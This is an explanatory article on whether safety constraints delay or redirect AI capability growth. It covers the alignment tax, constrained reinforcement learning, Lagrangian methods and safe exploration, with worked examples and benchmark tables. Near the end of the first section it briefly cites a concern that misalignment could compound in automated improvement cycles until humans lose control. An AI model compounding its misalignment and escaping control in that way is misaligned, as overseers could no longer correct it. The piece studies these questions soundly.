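# How safety constraints reshape capability trajectories over repeated improvement cycles

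## What does it mean for safety constraints to slow improvement or to redirect it?

AI developers improve their systems in rounds, called improvement cycles. In each cycle, they train a model to be more capable, train and filter it until they judge it safe enough, test it, and then use it or build on it to produce the next one. A capability trajectory is the change in what a line of systems can do over many cycles. A safety constraint is any requirement that rules out some systems, training steps or uses because of the harm they might do. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and a law that makes a company wait before it deploys a new model.

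Safety constraints often have drawbacks, and people disagree about what kind. A constraint might delay every gain and change nothing else. It might also change where AI development ends up, either by putting some abilities permanently out of reach or by leading to a different kind of system altogether. Writers on the subject often treat evidence of delay as evidence of a changed outcome, but a delayed gain may still arrive.

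### The improvement cycle in 2026

Until recently, finished models did little to help build their successors. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that as of May 2026 the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it counts lines and ignores quality. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

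People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) finds a similar pattern in its survey of 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. In nearly all of the papers, an automatic signal scores each change, while humans audit the outcomes and control deployment. The survey acknowledges that its coverage is limited because the most advanced loops run inside companies that publish only part of what they do.

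Researchers disagree about how much the models themselves speed up the cycle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half. It argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that the contribution of this extra computing power should be counted separately. If models supply most of the acceleration, keeping a new model out of research slows everything that follows, but if computing power supplies most of it, limiting computing power has a greater effect.

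### Where in the cycle a constraint applies

Some constraints apply only to the finished system, such as a rule that a model must pass certain tests before public release. If the developer is still allowed to use the untested model in-house, the rule may have little effect on the next improvement cycle.

Other constraints apply to every intermediate step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlines possible legislation that includes risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a general pacing of the frontier. According to the details quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and the government could block either. Anthropic has already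 held itself to a similar requirement, which concerned the quality of the work but had the visible effect of a delay. According to a passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation, and so put off the training run by at least six weeks.

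A constraint can also apply to the improvement process, regardless of the model's state. One example is a waiting period, during which developers may not use a new model to build its successors. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag, under which developers must do AI research with models some months old, from a freeze, under which no model above a chosen level of capability may do AI research. Limits on computing power, or "compute", also constrain the process. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute.

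A process constraint does not always change the capability trajectory. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the laboratory meets a requirement to use more compute for safety by reducing the customers' share, customers get worse service but capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes the compute from capability research instead, capabilities arrive later.

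### The alignment tax

The performance, money or time given up to make a system safe is usually called the "alignment tax", or sometimes the "safety tax".

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning adds time*, compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time, or two years more, whichever is less. He argued largely from analogy, for example that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. The precautions he lists would also lead the careful project to build a different system, which his time estimate doesn't capture. Its programmers would let the system optimise only small, relatively safe parts of itself, and would have to build by hand what the reckless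 project gets from further self-improvement. They would also reject components that they could not inspect.

The term "alignment tax" dates from August 2019, according to Wiktionary, when the computer scientist Paul Christiano used it in a talk and credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the forum LessWrong's entry on the term, the tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness. The entry also lists Christiano's two responses, which are to find the will to pay the tax or to reduce it. One way to reduce it is to speed up work on kinds of algorithm that are easier to align, which would redirect the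 field towards a different sort of AI.

Researchers then measured this tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave language models the same tests with and without a long prompt of 14 model conversations that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and took the difference in score as the tax. On some tests the larger models did better with the prompt, which is a negative tax, so the researchers titled that section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". In March 2022, the OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* added the economic concern that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

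*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separates three things that "alignment tax" had been used to mean. A performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned, so that it scores below the unaligned model's score of Z on some capability. Leike preferred to measure this tax by the extra compute the aligned model needs at run time to get back to Z. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (His second example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, comes to 30% by the same calculation, though he gives 40%.) Development taxes are the money, labour and computing that go into alignment. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, the 2022 model built on GPT-3, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 did. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took about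 nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought that by the time he was writing, his team could produce a pretty good model within three.

These are all costs of a single model. Leike considered successive models only when discussing AI systems that do alignment research. He reasoned that if this research costs 1% of what each new generation costs to develop, even a 1,000% tax on it would raise its cost to only 11%, which a developer could bear. He added that this holds only if the next generation's performance tax is not much higher than the current one's. Otherwise, the taxes end up "compounding from generation to generation".

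### Four effects in one example

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows by 10% per cycle without any safety constraint. The table compares this trajectory with three constrained ones.

| Cycle | No constraint | One-off 10% loss | Growth cut to 8% | Ceiling at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.33 | 2.16 | 2.59 |
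| 20 | 6.73 | 6.05 | 4.66 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 117.4 | 105.7 | 46.9 | 5.0 |

A one-off loss of 10% puts the constrained line behind by a fixed lag, equal to the number of cycles needed to make up the loss. At 10% growth per cycle, that is ln(1/0.9) / ln(1.1), or about 1.1 cycles. The lag can be short in calendar time. Favaro and Clark put the doubling time for the length of task that AI models can reliably complete at roughly four months. On that trend, a one-off 10% loss in task length is a delay of less than three weeks.

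If a safety constraint lowers capability growth from 10% to 8% per cycle, the constrained system has 83% of the unconstrained system's capability after 10 cycles and 40% after 50. It still reaches every level the unconstrained system reaches, but it needs about 24% more cycles, since ln(1.1) / ln(1.08) ≈ 1.24. It reaches the unconstrained system's cycle-10 level 2.4 cycles late and its cycle-50 level 11.9 cycles late. Making every cycle 24% longer, while keeping growth at 10% per cycle, would cause the same delay in calendar time.

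A safety constraint can lower the ceiling on capability. If the ceiling is 5, the constrained line matches the unconstrained line exactly until the seventeenth cycle, then stays at 5 however many more cycles follow.

A safety constraint redirects improvement when it changes the mix of skills a system develops. A single curve cannot show this change, so each skill has to be examined separately. For example, a system that scores 2.6 in both software and biology has the same arithmetic average as one that scores 3.9 in software and 1.3 in biology. Their geometric averages are 2.6 and about 2.25, so whether the second system seems to have lost capability depends on which average is used.

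The effect of a capability loss depends heavily on whether later models inherit it. For example, safety training might take 10% off the capability of every model. If developers build each successor from a copy that never had the safety training, every released model is 1.1 cycles behind and the gap never widens. If they build each successor from the safety-trained model and the damage carries over, each cycle multiplies capability by 1.10 × 0.90, or 0.99, so capability falls 1% each cycle. A before-and-after test on one model would show the same 10% loss in both cases. The fall from 10% growth to 8% amounts to an inherited loss of only 1.8% a cycle, which could easily pass for noise in a single test, but after six cycles it has reduced capability more than the one-off loss of 10%.

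The size of the gap at any one date cannot show whether a safety constraint is slowing improvement or redirecting it. A line whose growth is cut may be at 40% of its rival's level and still reach the same level later. The ceiling has no effect at cycle 10 and still produces a smaller gap than the growth cut at cycle 20, but it limits how far the line can ever go. Someone who claims that safety constraints redirect AI has to identify a level or a skill that the constrained line would fail to reach however many more cycles it had.

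Real growth is unlikely to hold at a steady 10%, and the main complication is that it may accelerate. If each model speeds up work on the next, a fixed lag of a few months corresponds to a widening gap in capability, even though the constraint doesn't change where development ends up. The resources needed for safety may also vary with the level of capability. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses this idea to reconcile two views of safety, as a problem to be solved once and as a permanent share of developers' resources. Both are special cases of a "safety tax" that depends on the technology's capability. A tax that falls to zero past some level leaves a fixed lag, while a tax that takes a constant share of research resources is closer to a lower growth rate. If the tax at some level exceeds the resources developers have, capability cannot rise past that level.

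### Who expects which effect

People who want to "pace" AI mostly want to delay it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promises that "Progress will still seem fast" and wants perhaps an extra year or two to advance alignment. For Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, pacing means choosing how fast development goes, whereas a pause halts it.

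People who think about competition are more likely to fear that safety constraints will become a growing handicap. Leike warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily. If he is right, a constraint that only causes a lag can still determine which company's line of systems survives, and therefore where improvement leads.

Some people also defend ceilings, usually conditionally. In his reply to Amodei, Lifland argues for preventing the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. This would act as a ceiling until people gained that knowledge, so if they eventually did, it would amount to a long delay. The view that safety changes the kind of system that gets built goes back to Yudkowsky's restrictions on design and Christiano's hope of favouring algorithms that are easier to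 align.

All of these positions compare a constrained capability trajectory with an unconstrained one that keeps climbing. Favaro and Clark give a reason to doubt that the unconstrained one would keep climbing. They write that in a fully automated cycle, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as the models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

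## When does a safety limit lower the best result a learner can reach?

A delay is easiest to tell from a lower ceiling when a single learner faces one fixed limit. If the learner can train for as long as it needs, delays don't affect its final result, so any remaining gap between the constrained and unconstrained results shows that the limit lowered the ceiling.

The theory for this case comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. Training changes the policy to raise J(π), the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. J(π) reflects harm only if the designer has built harm into the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues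 (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product and could damage itself or the plant, or injure people nearby.

The standard way to add a safety limit is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step now produces a cost as well as a reward, J_c(π) is the total cost the agent can expect, and the designer sets a limit d. The problem becomes:

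maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The limit lowers the highest achievable J(π) only when every top-scoring policy has a cost above d, in which case the constraint is binding. Otherwise, at least one top-scoring policy is still allowed, and the highest J(π) stays the same. The limit can never raise the highest J(π) because it only removes policies from consideration, but it may still improve the outcome people care about if the reward measures that outcome badly.

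To solve such problems, researchers usually fold the limit into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian, which Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, write in essentially this form:

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost above the limit. At the solution, λ is zero if the limit does not bind. If λ is positive, it equals the rate at which the best achievable reward would rise as the designer loosened the limit, which economists call the shadow price.

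### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which earns 10 on average and causes an accident with probability 0.1, or a safe route, which earns 6 and never causes one. The limit on the accident probability is 0.02. If the robot takes the short route on a share p of its trips, it earns 6 + 4p on average and has an accident probability of 0.1p. The limit therefore allows a p of at most 0.2, so the best policy takes the short route on 20% of trips and earns 6.8 on average, compared with 10 without the limit.

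Loosening the limit by 0.01 would let the robot take the short route on another 10% of trips and raise its best result by 0.4, so the shadow price is 0.4 / 0.01 = 40. For any limit d up to 0.1, the best result is 6 + 40d. At 0.1 the robot can take the short route every time, so above that the limit no longer lowers the best result and the shadow price is zero.

With these two routes, no amount of extra training gets the robot past 6.8, but making the short route safer raises that ceiling. If engineers cut the accident probability on the short route to 0.05, the robot can use it on 40% of trips and earn 7.6. If they cut it to 0.02, the limit no longer restricts the robot and it earns the full 10. The limit therefore lowers the robot's best result only until someone makes the short route safe enough.

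Suppose instead that the robot gets better at the short route, which comes to earn 20 with the same accident probability of 0.1. The unconstrained result rises from 10 to 20, the constrained result rises from 6.8 to 8.8, and the shadow price rises from 40 to 140. The constrained robot keeps improving but gets only a fifth of each gain on the short route, so the limit is closer to a lower growth rate than to a ceiling. A robot that hasn't yet discovered the short route earns 6 with or without the limit, so a developer who measured the limit's effect on earnings at that stage would find none.

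### Averages, certainties and several limits at once

The robot's best policy is partly random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that this is generally true of constrained problems, whereas an unconstrained problem always has a best policy that is not random. Operators often want a non-random policy anyway, and Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, cite reliability, safety and traceability as the reasons. If its policy cannot be random, the robot must always take the safe route and earns 6, so the same limit lowers its reward by 4 instead of 3.2.

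Under the random policy, the robot also runs a 10% risk of an accident on one trip in five. This is five times the limit, and the robot makes up for it by being more careful than necessary on the other four trips. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object to limits on expected cost for this reason. They trained a simulated car to reach goals with a cost budget of 25 per episode. A conventional Lagrangian learner earned a reward of 36.7 at an average cost of 19.2, but exceeded the budget in 29% of episodes. Their method, which penalises only the part of the cost above the budget, exceeded it in 9% of episodes and earned a reward of 33.3, about 9% less.

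The experiments also give rough shadow prices (the reward gained per unit of extra budget), because a trained agent's budget could be changed without retraining it. A larger budget clearly changed the reward in the navigation tasks, but hardly changed it in most tasks that penalised excessive speed.

When several limits apply, their effects on reward interact. In a harder version of the car task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires set separate budgets for entering hazard zones, touching vases and making vases move. With all three budgets at zero, the car's reward was −0.3. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased the reward to 2.4, and raising only the budget for moving vases increased it to 6.6. Raising both increased it to 13.3, a gain of 13.6, compared with 9.6 for the two separate gains added together. Someone who tested the removal of each limit separately would therefore underestimate how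 much the two together reduce the reward.

### A penalty in place of a limit

Many developers subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of harm instead of setting a limit. In the example, a penalty of 39 per accident leaves the short route worth 10 − 3.9 = 6.1. That is more than the other route's 6, so the robot always takes the short route and has five times as many accidents as the limit would allow. A penalty of 41 leaves the short route worth 5.9, so the robot never takes it. At exactly 40 the two routes tie, and the robot has no reason to take the short route 20% of the time rather than any other percentage, so no fixed penalty reliably produces the 6.8 policy.

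Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen without randomness. They minimise cos x while keeping sin x below some level ε, for x between 0 and 90 degrees. The right answer is between the two ends, where sin x = ε. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which violates the limit. With a coefficient above 1, it jumps to 0 degrees, which satisfies the limit far more cautiously than necessary. This matters for neural networks because a training run ends with one set of weights, and a network usually can't use a point halfway between two very different sets.

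Even when a suitable penalty coefficient exists, developers have to find it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that needed at least half of its parameters set to zero. Searching for the coefficient took seven complete training runs, while a method that works with the limit directly can take only one. They also argue that limits make developers more accountable, because relaxing a limit means changing a stated number, while a developer who lowers a penalty coefficient can call it routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may still break it on new data.

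### Searching for the price during training

Primal-dual methods adjust the price while the agent learns. The name refers to the two things that change, the policy (the "primal" variable) and the multiplier λ (the "dual" one). A typical version starts with λ at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its reward and cost.
2. Change the policy so as to raise reward minus λ times cost.
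3. Add to λ the excess cost, J_c(π) − d, multiplied by a step size. If the cost is under the limit this lowers λ, though never below zero.

A fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero.

In the two-route example, suppose the step size is 60 and the robot always takes whichever route is better at the current λ. A round on the short route exceeds the limit by 0.08, which raises λ by 4.8, and a round on the safe route stays 0.02 under the limit, which lowers λ by 1.2. Starting from zero, λ takes nine rounds to pass 40, and the robot breaks the limit in all nine. The robot then takes the safe route until λ drops below 40, returns to the short route for one round, and soon settles into a cycle of one short round and four safe ones.

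Over the whole cycle, the robot takes the short route 20% of the time, which is exactly right. No single round has the right policy, though, because the accident probability is always either 0.1 or zero. If training stops at a random moment, the developer has a one in five chance of deploying the dangerous version.

Real learners change their policies more gradually but have the same trouble. Lu and colleagues show a standard primal-dual method oscillating on a problem with just two actions. They note that the usual guarantees cover only a mixture of all the policies from the training run, so a developer would have to store every one and pick among them at random. To fix this, they add a small bonus for randomness, which makes the policy shift smoothly as λ changes, and prove that the final policy then comes close to the best one. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) blame the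 delay in λ, which leaves the agent unsafe while λ is too small and overcautious once it is too large. Their method applies an extra correction whenever the agent is over the limit. Some learners, such as the Lagrangian baselines in *SteinGate* (2026), kept exceeding the limit instead of settling within it.

### Checking the limit at each update

Achiam and colleagues wanted the policy to stay within the limit, or close to it, throughout training and not just at the end. Their method, constrained policy optimisation, uses data from the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of nearby policies. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that have an estimated cost of at most d and differ from the current policy by no more than a small amount δ. The method limits the difference because the estimates are reliable only for similar policies.

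They prove that the true cost of the new policy is then at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward or cost once for each step it lies in the future, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. The bound can be very loose. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, it permits an overshoot of about 1,400 times ε. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would never break the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical, so they use the approximate one.

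Belouadah and colleagues tested constrained policy optimisation with a cost limit of 25. The final cost was 19.6 with a four-legged robot but 33.3 with a car that had to reach buttons, so checking the limit at every update does not ensure that the agent meets it.

### From all policies to neural networks

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that when a learner can choose among all possible policies, setting the right penalty for unsafe behaviour and then optimising without the limit gives the same best value as solving the constrained problem directly. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the problem lacks the convex shape that usually guarantees such a result. The result still holds because an agent can mix policies. The robot could reach any point on the straight line between "always safe" and "always short" by mixing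 the two, and mixing fills the gaps between policies in larger problems too. Mixing also means that each further loosening of a limit gains at most as much as the one before.

A neural network can represent only some policies, and training finds only some of those. The 2019 proof holds approximately for networks that are flexible enough, but the paper's discussion section includes the caveat that this does not mean the problem can always be solved. Training makes small changes that improve the objective, so it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a very different policy would do better. Montenegro and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best policy overall, but their proof requires assuming "gradient domination", which roughly rules out bad local optima. Belouadah and colleagues make weaker assumptions and guarantee only that their method reaches a point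 where small changes have nearly stopped helping.

A safety limit can therefore rule out a neural network's best policy, as in the two-route example. It can also steer training towards a different local optimum, which may be better or worse than the one the network would find without the limit. Better training can help the network escape a bad local optimum, but not reach a policy that the limit forbids.

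### Constrained and unconstrained learners compared

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared an unconstrained learner with seven that take cost into account, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each learner trained ten times from different random starts, for 500 million steps each time, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table compares the unconstrained learner with the best cost-aware learner that finished within the limit.

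| Task (level) | Unconstrained reward | Unconstrained cost | Best reward within limit | Its cost | Share of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid moving under a low ceiling (1) | 5,230 | 20.2 | 4,848 | 17.3 | 93% |
| Two-legged walker avoiding hazards (1) | 8,262 | 15.0 | 9,137 | 16.2 | 111% |
| Pushing a block among hazards (1) | 64.5 | 227.7 | 64.3 | 24.4 | 100% |
| Arm reaching a target (1) | 205.9 | 84.8 | 176.6 | 6.2 | 86% |
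| Humanoid with a speed limit (1) | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12.0 | 45% |
| Reaching goals among hazards (2) | 30.0 | 97.3 | 73.3 | 24.6 | 244% |
| Six-legged robot using two legs (3) | 15.6 | 135.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1% |

In the first two tasks the unconstrained learner already stayed under 25, so the limit didn't bind. Yet with the humanoid under the low limit, the standard Lagrangian learner earned only 2,793 and the weakest cost-aware learner 1,847. The limit can't explain these losses, because it allowed the policy that earned 5,230. The walker's 11% gain means little because the margin of error on that task is around 30%.

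In the block-pushing result, cost fell by about 90% with almost no loss of reward, but neither learner was near its ceiling, so the result doesn't show whether the safety limit lowers the best reward a learner can reach. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far each update could move the policy, a setting unrelated to safety, the rewards of three of the cost-aware learners rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, with costs still close to 25.

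The humanoid with a speed limit is the most likely case of a real trade-off, since it is rewarded for moving forward but limited in how fast it can move. The six-legged robot had to keep four of its feet off the ground, and no learner that met this limit got it to walk. Walking on two legs may be impossible for that robot, or it may be too hard to learn in 500 million steps.

The goal-reaching task differs from the others because a policy within the limit earned 73.3, while an unconstrained learner earned only 30.0. The unconstrained learner could have used the same policy, so it failed to find the best one, most likely because it got stuck in a local optimum. Staying within the limit probably doesn't explain the better result, because another cost-aware learner earned 61.3 with a cost of 126.9, which was higher than the unconstrained learner's cost.

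The benchmark also supports two predictions of the theory. One of the seven learners used the same fixed penalty coefficient on every task. At the easiest level, its final cost was 1.0 with the speed-limited humanoid, which was far more cautious than necessary, and 150.8 when pushing the block. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the Lagrangian learner's limit, lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

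A learner's starting point can affect its result as much as the limit does. At the hardest level of the walker task, agents that trained under the limit from the start became too cautious and left part of their cost budget unused. Tomilin and colleagues got better results by imposing the limit only for the second half of training. The same approach failed with the robot arm, where all but one of the learners ended up over the limit.

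## What changes when every intermediate step must be safe?

Most of the learners described so far, including the Lagrangian ones, may break a safety limit during training as long as the final policy meets it. This does no harm in a simulator, but outside one it can injure a patient or wreck a robot. Safe exploration studies learning under a stricter rule. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) states the rule as "all intermediate policies must also be safe".

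Requiring every intermediate step to be safe can limit how well a learner eventually performs, even when requiring only the final policy to be safe would not. The best policy may be perfectly safe, but the learner may be unable to reach it without trying something dangerous or something it can't show to be safe in advance.

### SafeOpt

Much of the work on this problem builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The learner chooses repeatedly from a finite set of options. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of the option's value, f(x), and the learner must never try an option whose value is below a threshold h. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern can cause pain.

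Before it begins, the learner needs at least one option known to be safe, so that it has somewhere to start. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how much f can change per unit of distance between options. Without this bound, the option next to a safe one could be arbitrarily bad.

With both, the learner can show that some untried options are safe. If it knows the value of x to within ε, then another option x′ at distance d(x, x′) must be safe whenever

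f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The learner can now try these options too and use the results to show that others are safe. The safely reachable set is every option the learner can reach by repeating this step.

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each option a predicted value and a range of uncertainty. In each round it tries the most uncertain of the options that are already shown to be safe and might either be the best or help enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and gets within ε of the best option in the safely reachable set in a finite number of rounds. They don't guarantee finding the best safe option overall, and no algorithm with the same information could, because it couldn't show that options outside the reachable set are safe.

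*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to problems with several safety constraints separate from the reward, and proves the same kind of convergence for them.

### A gap between two safe regions

In a simple example, a machine has a single dial that runs from 0 to 10. Settings 0–4 and 7–10 are safe, and those in between are not. The reward equals the setting up to 9 and falls after that, so 9 is the best setting. At setting x, the safety margin, which must not drop below zero, is 4 − x on the left side of the unsafe gap and x − 7 on the right. The learner starts at 2 and assumes the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of the dial.

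At 2 the margin is 2. The margin can't fall to zero in less than one unit, so the learner can safely go to 3. The margin there is 1, which allows a move to 3.5, and the next two steps reach 3.75 and 3.875. Each step halves the distance to 4. After ten steps the learner is 0.002 short of 4, with a reward just below 4, and no number of further steps will take it to 7.

If only the final setting had to be safe, the learner would lose nothing here, because the best setting is safe. The loss of 5 comes entirely from requiring every intermediate step to be safe. The loss also depends on the starting point. A learner that starts at 8 with the same assumptions can show that 8.5 is safe, and from there that everything up to 9.25 is safe, so the best setting is within its range after two steps. The first learner could not detect its loss from its own record, because its gains shrink just as they would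 if 4 were the best possible setting.

Knowing the slope more accurately speeds up the first learner but doesn't get it across the unsafe region. The margin actually changes by only 1 per unit, and a learner that knew this could go from 2 to 4 in one step, but it would stop there. To show from the left side that 7 is safe, it would have to show that 5 and 6 are safe too, which they aren't. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) makes the general argument that a method relying on a slope bound can approve a distant point only if it also approves every point on the straight line to it. A single unsafe point on that line therefore prevents approval, even if the bound is exactly right.

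If the dial has only whole-number settings, overestimating the slope does change where the learner ends up. With an assumed slope of 2, it reaches 3 but can show that settings are safe only up to 3.5, so it never tries 4. It stays at 2 if the assumed slope is 3.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) notes that the slope bound is also hard to choose in practice. Its proposed method needs no such bound and uses the Gaussian process's uncertainty to decide what is safe. The method still aims only for the best point it can safely reach from its starting point, because finding the best safe point overall generally requires unsafe trials.

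### When caution causes a delay and when it causes a ceiling

A robot faces a harder problem than someone turning a dial, because an action that is harmless now can lead to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues therefore give the learner a rough model that lists, for each state and action, all the states that might come next. The learner may take an action only if it could stay safe forever from every state listed for that action.

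The safe region and the model limit each other. A vague model has long lists of possible outcomes, which rule out most actions, and a learner that can take few actions collects little data to improve the model. The algorithm alternates between finding the largest region the current model allows and using data from that region to shorten the lists. The region never shrinks, and the process stops when neither step changes anything. Yang and colleagues prove that the region can grow only if data from inside it give information about what happens outside, which requires a smoothness assumption, such as a slope bound.

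The algorithm was tested on small simulated tasks. In one, the learner controls the acceleration of an object on a line and must keep its position and speed within set ranges. In another, it controls a pendulum. The table shows how many rounds passed before the process stopped and how much the learner had explored by then, as a share of the largest region that could be kept safe with a perfect model.

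| Task | Starting conditions | Rounds | Share explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on a line | Standard (true slope of 1.73 known) | 8 | 100% |
| Object on a line | More accurate initial model | 3 | 100% |
| Object on a line | Much less accurate initial model | 11 | 100% |
| Object on a line | Assumed slope 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Object on a line | Assumed slope 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Object on a line | Smaller area known exactly at the start | 2 | 0.44% |
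| Pendulum | Standard | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | Less accurate initial model | 6 | 10% |
| Pendulum | Larger area known exactly at the start | 7 | 63% |

With the object on a line, a worse initial model only slowed the learner down. Overestimating the slope by 10% also only slowed it, adding two rounds, but overestimating it by 16% kept the learner to about 1% of the region, however long it ran. The drop is probably so sudden because positions and speeds are whole numbers in this task, so a learner can get stuck as it does on the whole-number dial. With the pendulum, a worse initial model lowered the limit on what the learner could eventually reach.

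Several of the learners that explored least also stopped soonest, so fast convergence does not indicate success. Even the standard pendulum learner missed almost half of the region. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rest may be out of reach for any safe learner with that starting knowledge, or that their algorithm may have missed part of what was reachable because it approximates one of the two steps to save computing time.

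### Only the connected part can be learned

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study the constrained Markov decision process and require the expected cost to stay under the limit in every training episode. Their algorithm samples many possible models of the environment and looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet the limit, with a small buffer, in every sampled model. The policy must also lead the agent into situations uncertain enough for it to learn from. Exploration ends when no safe policy does this.

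One proven guarantee is that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the final policy is close to the best policy that a continuous path of safe policies connects to one known to be safe at the start. The set of safe policies may consist of several separate pieces, so there may be a better safe policy that the guarantee doesn't cover.

The size of the buffer can determine whether two safe regions connect. Suppose the margin on the dial dipped to 0.1 between the two regions instead of falling below zero. A learner that required a margin of at least 0.05 could cross in small steps, but one that required 0.2 could not, because its own buffer would create a gap. Extra caution usually reduces reward only a little, but in a case like this it can make the entire region on the other side unreachable.

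A system that stays within the connected part can still improve. Vignola and colleagues tested a version of their method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The car began with a policy learned from recordings of earlier drives. Over three runs, it earned more reward than that policy and stayed safe throughout, while a version that checked only the average prediction had more serious collisions.

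### What widens the reachable set

Additional safe starting points can get a learner across a gap that more trials under the same rules can't. In the dial example, knowing that 8 is safe would be enough. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on tuning mobile networks, warns that a search with a poor starting set and cautious settings may end at the best point of the small region it explored. Finding additional starting points is difficult, however. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) note in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* that human experts usually have to supply safe data from each separate region.

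Li and colleagues propose using data from a related task instead. An engineer who wants to tune a real machine may already have results from a simulator, where unsafe settings hurt nobody. Their method models the two tasks together, so if the simulator and the machine behave alike where there is data from both, a setting that was safe in the simulator can count as safe on the machine without any trials in between. They prove that standard methods using data from only one task can't find disconnected safe regions. In their experiments, the method did find such regions using the transferred data.

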